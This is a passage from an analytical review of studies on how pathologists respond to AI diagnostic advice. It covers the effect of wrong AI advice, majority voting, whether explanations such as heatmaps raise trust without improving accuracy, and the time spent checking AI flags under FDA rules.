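They began with readings in which the first estimate, the AI output and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. The closer the AI output was to the first estimate, the closer the final estimate was to the AI output. But this would happen even if participants gave all advice the same weight. Someone who always moves halfway toward the advice ends up 2 points from advice that was 4 points away, and 20 points from advice that was 40 points away.

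The researchers recognised this and ran a second test. They took readings in which both the first and final estimates were off by more than 5 points, and compared the AI's influence when it was close to the first estimate with its influence when it was far away:

| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate, with a similar error | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | 78 | 139 |
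| Weight of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants seemed to give the AI more weight when it supported their mistake, and they felt more confident about the result. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence of confirmation bias.

The confidence figures are worrying because agreement with the AI feels like independent support. Agreement is a good reason to feel more certain when the two parties rarely make the same mistake. But a pathologist and an AI model may both overestimate the tumour share for the same reason, such as crowded tissue that is hard to count, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems.

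The difference in weights is less convincing. In the first group, the researchers kept only readings where the AI and the final estimate were wrong in the same direction, but they didn't apply this filter to the second group. Selecting for shared errors tends to make the AI and the final estimate look closely linked. It is also hard to separate the influence of two numbers that are nearly the same. If the first estimate is 40%, the AI output is 44% and the final estimate is 43%, a difference of one or two points changes the apparent weight a great deal.

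Time pressure weakened the link found in the first test from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that hurried participants accepted the AI output whether or not it matched their own view. A simpler explanation may be that people who move further towards all advice end up closer to it even when it is far from their first estimate, which alone would weaken the link.

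### Wrong advice about liver cancer

The strongest evidence that wrong AI output changes diagnoses comes from *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk et al., 2020). In the study, eleven Stanford pathologists used software to distinguish the two most common types of primary liver cancer, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. The distinction can decide whether a patient is offered a liver transplant, which is an accepted treatment for the first but often ruled out for the second.

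The pathologist chose a small area of tumour and uploaded it. Within seconds, the screen showed a probability for each type and a heatmap of the regions most consistent with it. The probability served as a confidence cue and the heatmap as an explanation.

Each pathologist read 80 slides twice, once with the software and once without, at least two weeks apart. They used the software for half the slides in each session, so practice should have helped them about equally with and without it. This design addresses the main weakness of the tumour-percentage experiment.

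Average accuracy hardly changed. The pathologists made 790 correct diagnoses out of 880 without AI (89.8%) and 804 with it (91.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. The software alone was right 84.2% of the time. But the results look very different once they are split by whether the software was right:

| | Effect of AI on the odds of a correct diagnosis | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
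| Software right | Multiplied by 4.29 | 2.36 to 7.79 |
| Software wrong | Multiplied by 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.51 |

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose a pathologist working alone has an 80% chance of diagnosing a particular slide correctly, which gives odds of 4. Correct AI advice raises the odds to about 17, or a 94% chance, while wrong advice lowers them to about 1, or a 50% chance.

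Those effects held at every level of experience, including among liver specialists. Each comparison used the same slides with and without AI, so the fall can't be due to the software making its mistakes on harder slides.

Kiani and colleagues also report that the pathologists seemed to rely on the AI more for difficult tumours. On poorly differentiated tumours, which have lost many of the features of the tissue they came from, unaided accuracy was 76%. Accuracy with AI was 95% when the software was right and 31% when it was wrong. Comparing the 31% with the 76% exaggerates the harm, because the 76% covers all the difficult tumours, while the 31% covers only those the software got wrong, many of which were probably harder for pathologists too.

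The researchers also found a significant improvement when they left out two of the 11 pathologists, who didn't fit their definitions of specialist, non-specialist or trainee. Those two were the most accurate group without AI and did worse with it, going from 155 correct diagnoses out of 160 to 149. Leaving them out makes the software look more helpful, so the result for all 11 is safer to use.

The probabilities and heatmaps didn't protect the readers from wrong advice, although the study can't show whether the readers would have done better or worse without them. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a recent review, presents the experiment as unusually clear evidence that the same software can improve diagnoses or make them worse.

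### Ignoring good advice

Pathologists can also miss cancers by rejecting correct AI output. In the study of larynx biopsies by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, pathologists missed an invasive carcinoma in 35 of the 312 AI-assisted readings of slides that contained one. The AI had detected the carcinoma in 16 of those 35 readings. It missed the carcinoma in the other 19, five of which overturned a correct diagnosis.

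In another 15 readings, the software correctly predicted carcinoma but the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia. The software's confidence was high in 12 of these. So in this study, pathologists missed more carcinomas by rejecting correct advice than by giving up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

Overall, the pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% without AI to 88.8% with it, or about 19 fewer missed carcinomas across the 312 readings. They also corrected the software on all three slides where it misclassified high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma, even though its confidence was high on two of them.

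The five overturned diagnoses differed in seriousness. One head and neck specialist accepted a prediction of high-grade dysplasia, which would still lead to close attention. A newly qualified pathologist and an experienced one outside that specialty accepted predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. This pattern would fit if expertise makes such errors less serious, but five readings are too few to establish that.

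### Wrong advice about Gleason grades

In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) used an online survey to study how much pathologists rely on AI in Gleason grading, and whether giving them information about the AI changes that reliance. Each participant graded with and without AI advice, and the quality of the advice varied.

According to the review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, the participants were willing to trust the AI regardless of its accuracy. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, adds that they made decisions faster with AI. If people follow right and wrong advice about equally, they may be deciding faster only because they look at the tissue less carefully. This could easily happen in Gleason grading, where a suggestion that is one grade group too high will often seem reasonable.

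But the survey is weaker evidence than the liver experiment. Meyer and colleagues recruited participants through an open Facebook group and didn't verify their credentials. People answering a survey also have less reason to be careful than pathologists signing a report. The study supports the concern that pathologists follow poor grading advice, but it can't show how often they would do so at work.

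### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Researchers have suggested training, pop-up warnings and cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case before they accept advice, for example through a second read. Studies outside pathology have found that such methods can reduce over-reliance, though they can also make people reject good advice.

Pathologists can still be misled by the AI after making their own judgement. Participants in the tumour-percentage experiment all gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's, yet they overturned 38 correct judgements. They had made those estimates at least two weeks earlier, though, and may have forgotten them. A pathologist who has just entered a diagnosis might defend it more firmly.

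*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations and messages designed to change radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that more explanation doesn't solve the problem. Some radiologists consulted a wrong suggestion and still reached the right answer. These cases made up 13% of correct decisions and took an average of 89 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for all cases. The difference may be because resisting bad advice takes extra time, or because the AI's mistakes were on mammograms that were slower to read.

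### Majority voting

The remedy tested in the most detail in pathology is combining the decisions of several pathologists who have each used AI. Gu, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) with 32 participants from ten US medical centres: 18 pathologists, ten trainees and four medical students.

The participants looked for mitoses (dividing cells) in 48 images of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The number of mitoses helps determine the tumour's grade, but they are small and easy to confuse with other dark cells. The images contained 88 mitoses, according to an answer key that three doctors set with the help of an antibody stain that marks dividing cells.

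Participants first searched the images for mitoses without AI. At least three months later, they searched the same images, now flipped or rotated, with boxes around the cells the AI had identified as mitoses. They could hide the boxes, change the AI's sensitivity and open a card with a heatmap, a confidence score and similar examples. Three of the 32 participants hardly used the AI, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. Fourteen of the other 29 never opened a card.

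Gu and colleagues used two measures of reliance, which separate following good advice from resisting bad advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong judgements corrected with right advice ÷ all wrong judgements where the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right judgements where the advice was wrong

If a pathologist is wrong about 20 cells that the AI gets right, and corrects 15 of them after seeing the AI's output, their relative AI reliance is 0.75. If they are also right about 10 cells that the AI gets wrong, and keep their answer on 7, their relative self-reliance is 0.70. A pathologist can score high on both measures only by telling good advice from bad, because always accepting the AI's output gives scores of 1 and 0, and always ignoring it gives 0 and 1.

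Unlike the 7% and 57% in the tumour-percentage experiment, relative self-reliance counts only the cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement. It also covers omissions, so if a participant had found a mitosis alone but dropped it when the AI didn't mark it, this counted as over-reliance.

The researchers then formed groups at random and counted a cell as a mitosis only if more than half the group had marked it. The members never met or discussed the images.

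| | One pathologist with AI | Three | Five | Nine | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.878 | – |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.967 | – |
| Precision (share of marked cells that were mitoses) | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| Recall (share of mitoses found) | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.841 |

On average, individual participants gave up about a quarter of their correct judgements when the AI was wrong. Groups of three gave up less than 4%, and larger groups did only slightly better.

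Majority voting worked here because the pathologists made different mistakes. The AI's false boxes persuaded some of them to mark the wrong cells, but most of these cells did not get more than half the votes.

The rise in self-reliance probably exaggerates the benefit, though. If each of three members independently had a 26.5% chance of giving way, at least two would do so about 17% of the time, giving a score of about 0.83, well below the reported 0.964. Part of the gap may arise because the group score uses a different set of cells, only those the group's majority got right without AI. This favours easier cells where few people would give way.

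Accuracy also improved less than reliance did. The differences in recall could all be due to chance, and precision was significantly better only in groups of five or more. Even these tests may overstate the significance of the differences, because the researchers formed 100 overlapping groups of each size from the same few participants. The software alone had higher precision than any of the groups in the table, with about the same recall, so voting mostly recovered accuracy that individual participants had lost by using good software badly.

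Some of the gain may have been unrelated to AI. Voting also removes ordinary slips, such as overlooking a cell or clicking on the wrong one. Participants had received feedback on their mistakes after the first round, so some may have improved by the second.

Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares. In the liver study, pathologists were right 31% of the time on difficult tumours when the software was wrong. If three of these pathologists voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 23% of the time. Voting would help with scattered mistakes, like those in the mitosis study, but could lower accuracy on the slides where wrong advice is most persuasive.

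Having the members vote separately also matters. In Articulate Pro, the second pathologist could see both the AI output and the first pathologist's opinion, so the same wrong suggestion could influence both. A laboratory that already asks for second opinions on difficult cases could hide the AI output from the second reader. This would give the patient at least one opinion unaffected by the software, and would cost no more than the review the laboratory already does.

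## Whether explanations raise trust without improving grading

In the liver cancer study by Kiani and colleagues, wrong advice misled pathologists even though they had a heatmap to check it against. A broader criticism is that explanations make pathologists trust software more without improving their diagnoses. This claim is sometimes called the "explainability paradox", but the study that brought the phrase into pathology was about a different question.

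### What the original study asked

Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, studied how people who work in pathology interpret explanations of AI output. Their example was Ki-67, the stain for dividing cells, which software can use to estimate the percentage of tumour cells that are positive. Masaryk University's *Explainable AI*, a set of teaching slides, lists the 25 people who answered the questionnaire: 12 consultants, six researchers, four trainees and three technicians. They looked at seven examples of five kinds of display:

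| Display | What it showed for Ki-67 |
|---|---|
| Attribution map | The pixels that mattered most for one cell, or for all the positive cells in a region |
| Concept attribution | The features that counted most towards "positive" |
| Prototypes | Typical positive and negative cells from the same region |
| Counterfactuals | Artificial cells that changed step by step from negative to positive, with the model's label for each |
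| Trust scores | Cells with low-confidence labels, for the pathologist to review |

The last of these is really a confidence cue. Respondents answered four questions about how understandable, informative and valuable each example was. According to ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, which describes the survey's code, the team mocked up some of the examples with image-morphing software. The answers could therefore show which ideas appealed to people, but not whether a working version would reflect the model's calculation.

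Respondents clearly preferred visual explanations. Plass and colleagues, who include most of the study's authors, cite it for the risk that ambiguous visual explanations can feed confirmation bias. If a heatmap colours a gland red, a pathologist who thinks the gland is cribriform may assume that the software responded to the sieve-like holes, when it actually responded to a darker stain. On this reading, the paradox is that a simple picture is easy to use partly because pathologists can fill in the reason themselves.

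The questionnaire included no diagnostic task, so it couldn't test whether explanations improve accuracy. The researchers didn't conclude that explanations are useless. *Joining Forces for Pathology Diagnostics with AI Assistance* (2024), an overview of the EMPAIA project, draws on what appears to be the same survey. It describes interfaces that let pathologists explore causal relationships as essential for keeping people involved in decisions.

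### The stronger claim as an argument

The stronger claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanations raise the trust that pathologists report.
2. Explanations don't make diagnoses more accurate than the AI's prediction does by itself.
3. The extra trust is therefore unearned.

An explanation can raise a pathologist's trust in the software and leave overall accuracy unchanged, yet still cause new mistakes. Suppose a pathologist who sees only the software's grades gets 85 of 100 biopsies right, and still gets 85 right after the developers add a heatmap. The pathologist might have made the same 100 decisions and felt better about them. Or the heatmap might have persuaded the pathologist to accept five more correct grades and five more wrong ones, preventing five mistakes but causing five new ones.

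More trust could even be a good thing if the pathologist had been underrating accurate software. What matters is whether trust depends on the software being right, which researchers could measure like this:

trust gap = average trust when the AI is right − average trust when the AI is wrong

Suppose pathologists rate their trust in the software at 7.0 out of 10 when its grade is right and 5.0 when it is wrong, and that adding heatmaps raises these ratings to 7.5 and 6.5. Trust has gone up in both cases, but the gap between the two ratings has halved from 2.0 to 1.0, so trust has become a worse guide to whether the software is right. The added trust from an explanation is justified if the explanation widens this gap.

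### Trust in heatmaps for Gleason grading

The most direct evidence that explanations raise trust in AI for Gleason grading comes from *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025), which tested five attribution methods with all 15 pathologists in the pathology department of the University Hospital of Augsburg, Germany. The screen showed the biopsy, the software's Gleason patterns in colour, a bar chart of its certainty and the heatmaps. Each pathologist assessed between one and five slides, and together they completed 44 questionnaires.

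In 27 of the 44, the pathologist agreed that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy. In 29, they found the explanations helpful, and in 36 they agreed that the explanations made the AI easier to understand.

The 27 favourable answers could have come from as few as six of the 15 pathologists, because each could fill in up to five questionnaires. The pathologists also never rated the software without its heatmaps, so their answers show that many of them believed the heatmaps had raised their trust, but not how much it changed.

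Manz and colleagues used ten slides that the AI had generally graded accurately, so it was reasonable to trust the software. The study can't show whether the heatmaps would have been just as reassuring on slides with wrong grades, a question Manz and colleagues leave to future work. They also didn't measure the accuracy of the pathologists' own grades, so their results have no bearing on whether explanations improve grading.

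The researchers noticed that the colours also confused participants. Red meant pattern 5 in the overlay of predicted patterns, but in one type of heatmap it meant the area that mattered most to the prediction, so a benign gland could be red just because it had influenced the model. Participants also found it hard to tell the prediction from its explanation, and anyone who confuses the two can't reliably say which one raised their trust.

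Each method produced a general heatmap and a set of heatmaps for individual Gleason patterns. Grad-CAM's general heatmap was inverted by mistake, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least. Grad-CAM still ranked second of the five methods, behind a refined version called Grad-CAM++. Pathologists may be unable to tell a heatmap from its opposite, or they may have based their ranking on Grad-CAM's pattern-specific heatmaps, which weren't inverted and which they preferred in 33 of the 44 questionnaires.

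Manz and colleagues think the ranking reflects a preference for broad coloured regions over scattered pixels. Integrated gradients, which produces scattered pixels, received five negative comments and no positive ones, yet it was among the more faithful methods in the large comparison of whole-slide heatmaps. That comparison scored tiles rather than pixels, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but together they are a reason not to choose a method by popularity alone.

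### Trust when the prediction is wrong

In the blood cell study by Mehmood and colleagues, some of the software's predictions were wrong. Three haematopathologists, who specialise in blood diseases, each looked at 50 different images of single white blood cells. They saw the software's label, its confidence and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and rated the heatmap before they knew the correct label. In 68% of cases, they agreed that the heatmap increased their trust, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

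The haematopathologists then saw the correct label and said how the heatmap had affected their trust. Trust rose for 130 of the 150 images, stayed the same for 18 and fell for two. Mehmood and colleagues report that for the 15 images the software got wrong, trust fell in nine cases and stayed the same or rose in six.

These figures contradict each other, because trust can't have fallen for nine wrong predictions if it fell for only two images overall. If the overall count is right, the heatmaps didn't lower trust for at least 13 of the 15 wrong predictions. If the figure of nine is right, the result is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps exposed errors. The raters knew the correct label when they answered, which alone could have lowered their trust.

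*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) more clearly supports the idea that extra trust can be unearned. When the model was right, participants were fairly confident in it with or without an explanation, so the first number in the trust gap stayed about the same. When it was wrong, their confidence, the second number, tended to rise as the display explained more, and they were more willing to accept the wrong prediction. The study did not use tissue slides, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in pathology.

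High ratings can also reflect generous raters. *Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears* describes a simple check. Two haematopathologists rated galleries of the 20 cells with the highest attention scores and galleries of 20 random cells from the same patients, without knowing which was which. If random cells scored almost as well in such a test, high ratings would be weak evidence that the explanation was good. The Augsburg and blood cell studies had no such control.

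### What explanations add to accuracy

No published pathology experiment appears to have tested the second premise by showing the same predictions with and without an overlay. The closest is the Gleason grading survey by Meyer and colleagues, in which 116 pathologists and pathology students assessed 12 biopsies. The survey compared no AI, the AI's recommendation alone, and the recommendation with information about the software's accuracy and how it made decisions.

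Participants were right 87% of the time without AI and 92% with it. The extra information made no significant difference. This fits the second premise, but the information was about the algorithm in general, not the biopsy on the screen. There was also little room for improvement, since at 92% the average participant got only about one of the 12 biopsies wrong.

Meyer and colleagues found that reliance correlated with participants' general beliefs about how useful AI is, but not with their opinions of the particular tool. So asking pathologists whether they trust a system may be a poor way to find out whether they follow its advice.

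Outside pathology, a study of brain scans separated the effect of the AI's prediction from that of its explanation. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them trainees, to judge whether each of 25 MRI scans showed glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the neurosurgeons answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a final time after seeing a heatmap meant to explain that prediction.

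| Stage | Average accuracy | Equivalent number of scans out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% | 20.6 |
| After seeing the prediction | 87.7% | 21.9 |
| After also seeing the heatmap | 88.5% | 22.1 |
| AI alone | 88.0% | 22 |

The prediction added 5.2 percentage points. The heatmap added another 0.8, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

Jin and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods and picked the one that best reflected the model's decisions, so a careless choice of heatmap doesn't explain the result. They think the heatmap didn't help because it lacked reasons and clinical features that would help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction. The neurosurgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, so their accuracy as a group ended up close to the AI's.

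The study's design made it hard to detect any benefit from the heatmap. The neurosurgeons always saw it last, after they had already answered twice. The AI was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so they had few errors to catch. A pathologist who sees a grade and a heatmap together might also use them differently.

The study by Jin and colleagues can't show whether explanations raise trust. It measured neurosurgeons' trust before the first scan and after the last one, by which time they had seen both predictions and heatmaps, so any change could have come from either. In pathology, the SMILY image search study came closest to finding more trust without better grading, but it tested search controls, not explanations of a prediction.

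### Evidence against the claim

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance rose in 23 of 34. The performance result appears to be strong evidence that explanations improve accuracy.

However, the review attributes the neurosurgeons' whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% to assistance that included explanations, although most of it came before they saw a heatmap. If other studies in the count compared AI with explanations to no AI, their improvements could also be due mainly to the predictions.

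Ud Din and colleagues found that studies of attribution maps more often linked them to better opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies of named features and example cases found that both opinions and decisions improved. The criticism that explanations raise trust without improving grading may therefore apply more to attribution maps than to explanations in general.

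*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions. The average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain is small, but it shows that explanations can improve accuracy in some medical tasks.

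Explanations may help more when they show people where to look. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which marking the relevant area on an X-ray improved physicians' accuracy. That task is closer to searching a lymph node for metastases than to Gleason grading.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To isolate the effect of an explanation on Gleason grading, researchers would need three arms:

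| Arm | What the pathologist sees |
|---|---|
| A | The biopsy only |
| B | The biopsy and the software's grade |
| C | The biopsy, the same grade and the explanation |

The difference between arms A and B is the effect of the advice, and the difference between B and C is the effect of the explanation. Each pathologist could take part in all three arms, with different biopsies in each, as long as the researchers assigned the biopsies at random.

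Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran an experiment with radiologists. One group had no AI help, another saw an AI diagnosis without an explanation, and others saw a diagnosis with an explanation. The radiologists made 2,020 assessments in total.

A fourth arm could show the software's grade with a fake explanation, such as a heatmap with its colours shuffled. If the fake raised trust as much as the real one, the increase would come from having a picture, whatever it showed. Researchers could do this safely with old biopsies because the answers wouldn't affect anyone's treatment.

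The experiment would also need many wrong predictions. Suppose pathologists are right 90% of the time in arm B and the explanation raises this to 92%. Researchers would need about 3,200 independent readings per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they looked only at biopsies the software had graded wrongly, and the explanation raised accuracy on those from 50% to 65%, they would need only about 170 per arm. These figures are rough because readings by the same pathologist aren't independent, but the second experiment is far more practical.

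If a study included so many errors that the software was wrong on half the biopsies, pathologists would soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers could instead limit the share of errors and recruit more pathologists.

Pathologists should rate their trust in each prediction before they learn the correct answer, so that researchers can calculate the trust gap. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a useful version of this approach, in which 85 clinical participants judged 20 chest X-ray cases for each type of explanation and rated how much the explanation had helped them tell whether the AI was right. The researchers could then compare these ratings with how much the explanations had actually helped. They also told participants that each type of explanation came from a different AI model, so that opinions of one wouldn't carry over to the next.

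### Better explanations and training

One reply to the criticism is that heatmaps are poor explanations and that better ones, such as GleasonXAI's named features, would improve accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes such explanations as ones clinicians can audit directly, though labeling the features takes work.

Pathologists don't all use the same features. When Sun and colleagues compared the top five features that three pathologists used for their diagnoses, any two pathologists shared only two or three on average. An explanation that matches one pathologist's reasoning could therefore seem odd to another who would make the same diagnosis.

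The explanation that users trust most may not be the best one. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about three kinds of explanation for software that stages cancer from scans. The kind that resembled clinical reasoning created the most trust. A more abstract kind lowered confidence when it revealed errors in how the software had reached its overall decision. Lower trust was the right response to those errors, but it would have made the explanation look worse in a study that measured only average trust.

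A second reply is that pathologists need training to use explanations well. Those in Augsburg had only a short introduction and tutorial, and about half had no previous experience with AI. Manz and colleagues recommend more education. Even a few minutes of training on what each colour means might have prevented the confusion over red.

The results from Meyer and colleagues suggest that telling pathologists general facts about an algorithm isn't enough. Google's specific advice about grade group 1 was more promising. Similar training for heatmaps could use real cases in which the heatmap highlighted the right gland but the grade was wrong.

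Researchers could test training and explanations together by randomly assigning pathologists to receive both, only one, or neither. This would show whether explanations help only people who know how to read them. It would also show whether training works without explanations. Training alone would be cheaper for a hospital to provide.

### Finding errors and auditing software

Explanations can also help people find errors. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a tissue fold or a scanner artefact, which would suggest the model has learned something irrelevant to the disease. A pathologist who notices this has good reason to doubt the prediction.

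A heatmap in the right place is much weaker evidence that the prediction is correct. Mehmood and colleagues sorted their test images by whether the heatmap and the prediction were right:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap in the right place** | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| **Heatmap in the wrong place** | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The prediction was wrong 40% of the time when the heatmap was in the wrong place (0.6% of all cases out of 1.5%), compared with about 2% of the time when it was in the right place. But misplaced heatmaps were so rare that three quarters of all errors occurred when the heatmap was in the right place. A pathologist who relied on the heatmap to catch mistakes would therefore miss most of them. These percentages are rough, since they imply more errors than the paper's overall accuracy of about 99% allows.

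Heatmaps for wrong predictions were also more spread out, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.44 for correct ones, on a scale where 1 is completely even. A wide spread could warn a pathologist of a possible error, though they may learn little from it beyond what a confidence score would show, because the spread closely followed the model's confidence (a correlation of −0.91).

Developers can get more from explanations than a pathologist with a single slide can, because they can look for patterns across many slides and change the software. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used heatmaps to uncover biases in datasets of skin, breast and lung tumours. The method can reveal a bias from single images, often without extra labels.

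*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* describes another approach, HIPPO, which adds or removes tissue in a digital slide and reruns the model to see how its output changes. In tests, models that detect breast cancer metastases could overlook small tumours, and non-tumour tissue could cause errors. These findings would be useful to a hospital choosing between models even if its pathologists never saw an explanation.

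Researchers can also use explanations to discover new features of disease. Plass and colleagues describe software that predicted survival from bowel cancer slides. When experts examined the slides it had marked as high risk, they noticed small groups of tumour cells close to fat. This feature would need separate studies before anyone used it in diagnosis.

A three-arm experiment wouldn't measure any of these benefits. Suppose developers learn from heatmaps that a grading model relies on one hospital's staining, and they correct the problem before the experiment begins. Pathologists in both AI arms would then use the corrected model, so comparing those arms could show no benefit from explanations even though the heatmaps had led to more reliable grades in both.

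## The time it takes to check AI output

A pathologist who uses a heatmap or a list of features to judge whether the software is right has to fit that work in among the day's other slides. AI saves time only if it shortens the reading by more than the checking adds:

time with AI = reading time + (number of flags × average time to check each flag)

In an invented example, a pathologist working alone takes 90 seconds to read a slide. AI shows the pathologist where to look first, which cuts the reading time to 60 seconds, but each spot it flags takes another five seconds to check. If it flags two spots of cancer and four harmless ones, the total is 60 + 6 × 5 = 90 seconds, so the AI saves no time. Without the four false flags, the total would be 70 seconds.

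Some flags take far longer than five seconds because looking at the spot doesn't settle the question. If one flag in 20 leads to ten minutes of extra work on a stain or a second opinion, the average time per flag rises by 30 seconds, so the few slow checks take more time in total than all the quick ones. A slide with six flags then takes 270 seconds on average.

False flags increase quickly when developers try to make software miss less. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, tested software that searches for mitoses (dividing cells). At one threshold it found 65% of them, with about 0.4 false flags for each correct one. A lower threshold found 85%, with 3.6 false flags for each correct one. For every 100 mitoses on the slides, the lower threshold would find 20 more but add about 280 false flags. At three seconds each, dismissing those would take 14 minutes.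 Still, the pathologists who tried the software usually turned its sensitivity up, because they would rather reject false flags themselves than risk missing something.

### Why a clear result is harder to check

A pathologist can quickly check what the AI has flagged, but checking a slide with no flags, such as one of a lymph node, means reading all of it. That takes about as long as reading it without AI, so the pathologist saves time only by leaving the result unverified.

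Suppose the software clears 100 slides but has missed a cancer on one of them. At 90 seconds per slide, a pathologist would need two and a half hours to read them all. A random sample of ten would take 15 minutes to read, but would have only a 10% chance of including the slide with the cancer.

Random checks are more useful for estimating how often the software misses cancer overall. If a hospital reads 300 unflagged slides and finds no cancer, the miss rate among such slides could plausibly be as high as 1%. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the hospital would have to read about 3,000 slides and find no cancer, which would take 75 hours. It would also need to repeat at least some of these checks after changing its scanner or updating the software.

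The pathologists in Articulate Pro ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function, although a result of no cancer takes the longest to check. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists keep examining all the tissue, so that they don't overlook a cancer the software has missed. Pathologists who do this full examination save little or no reading time on an unflagged slide. They could still save time later, for example if they also find nothing and feel confident enough not to order a stain.

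### Displays that limit the checking

Developers can reduce the work of checking by showing fewer flags. Paige Prostate's crosshair marks only the most suspicious spot on each slide. One confirmed spot is enough to show that a slide contains cancer, but not to grade the cancer or measure its length, which Paige leaves to its second module.

Even with one flag per slide, false flags add up across a patient's slides. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the US regulator's record, lists a specificity of 94.0%, so the software wrongly flags 6% of benign slides. If these errors were independent, a man with nine benign slides would have a 43% chance of at least one false flag. In Articulate Pro, the software flagged 34% of benign cases in the second-read phase and 10% in the concurrent phase. False flags clustering in the same patients could explain these lower figures, but so could the study's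 different patients and reference standard.

Paige's grading module can also fade benign tissue so that suspicious areas stand out. Another module does the same for perineural invasion (cancer growing along or around nerves). Fading should shorten the search, but it creates the same problem as an unflagged slide. If the software misclassifies cancer as benign, it will fade the cancer, and the pathologist will have to view the slide without fading to have a fair chance of noticing it.

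Other developers leave the tissue uncovered until the pathologist asks for help. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes Mihm, a tool for diagnosing skin growths. Dermatopathologists who advised on the design wanted to see as much of the slide as possible, so Mihm draws plain circles around suspicious regions instead of a heatmap. It shows the circles and the diagnosis only after the pathologist opens the AI menu.

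A pathologist who is sure of a diagnosis can therefore ignore Mihm and spend no time checking it. But this arrangement depends on pathologists knowing when they need help. Someone who confidently mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole has no reason to open the menu. Requa and colleagues tested the software's accuracy on 3,821 slides, but that test doesn't show how often pathologists would open the overlay or whether it would save them time.

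### What US authorisation requires

In the United States, regulators also control when pathologists see the output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate's detection module in September 2021, after a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 without. According to CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021), AI improved cancer detection on individual slides by an average of 7.3% and didn't affect readings of benign slides. The FDA noted that the study hadn't examined the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which depend on all of their slides.

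A later FDA clearance document (2025) sets out how US pathologists are meant to use Paige Prostate. They review the slide and reach a diagnosis before activating the software. It then classifies the slide as suspicious or not and, if suspicious, gives a single location. The pathologist can look again and change the diagnosis, but must complete the full standard evaluation whatever the software's output. Under these rules, the software can't make the reading itself faster, and checking its output takes extra time.

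That document clears a similar tool, Galen Second Read, now called Ibex Prostate Detect (CAP TODAY, *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect*, 2025). The tool analyses only cases that a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign. When it flags a slide, it displays a score and a heatmap, which the pathologist can fade or switch off. Under the label, pathologists must not use the output to rule out cancer or to skip the normal assessment.

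The FDA's database lists the decision date as 24 January 2025. In May 2026, Browning and colleagues still described Paige's detection module as a second-read device in the United States. The module has separate regulatory marks for the UK and Europe, and pathologists in Articulate Pro could use it concurrently.

### Layered evidence in xPath and NaviPath

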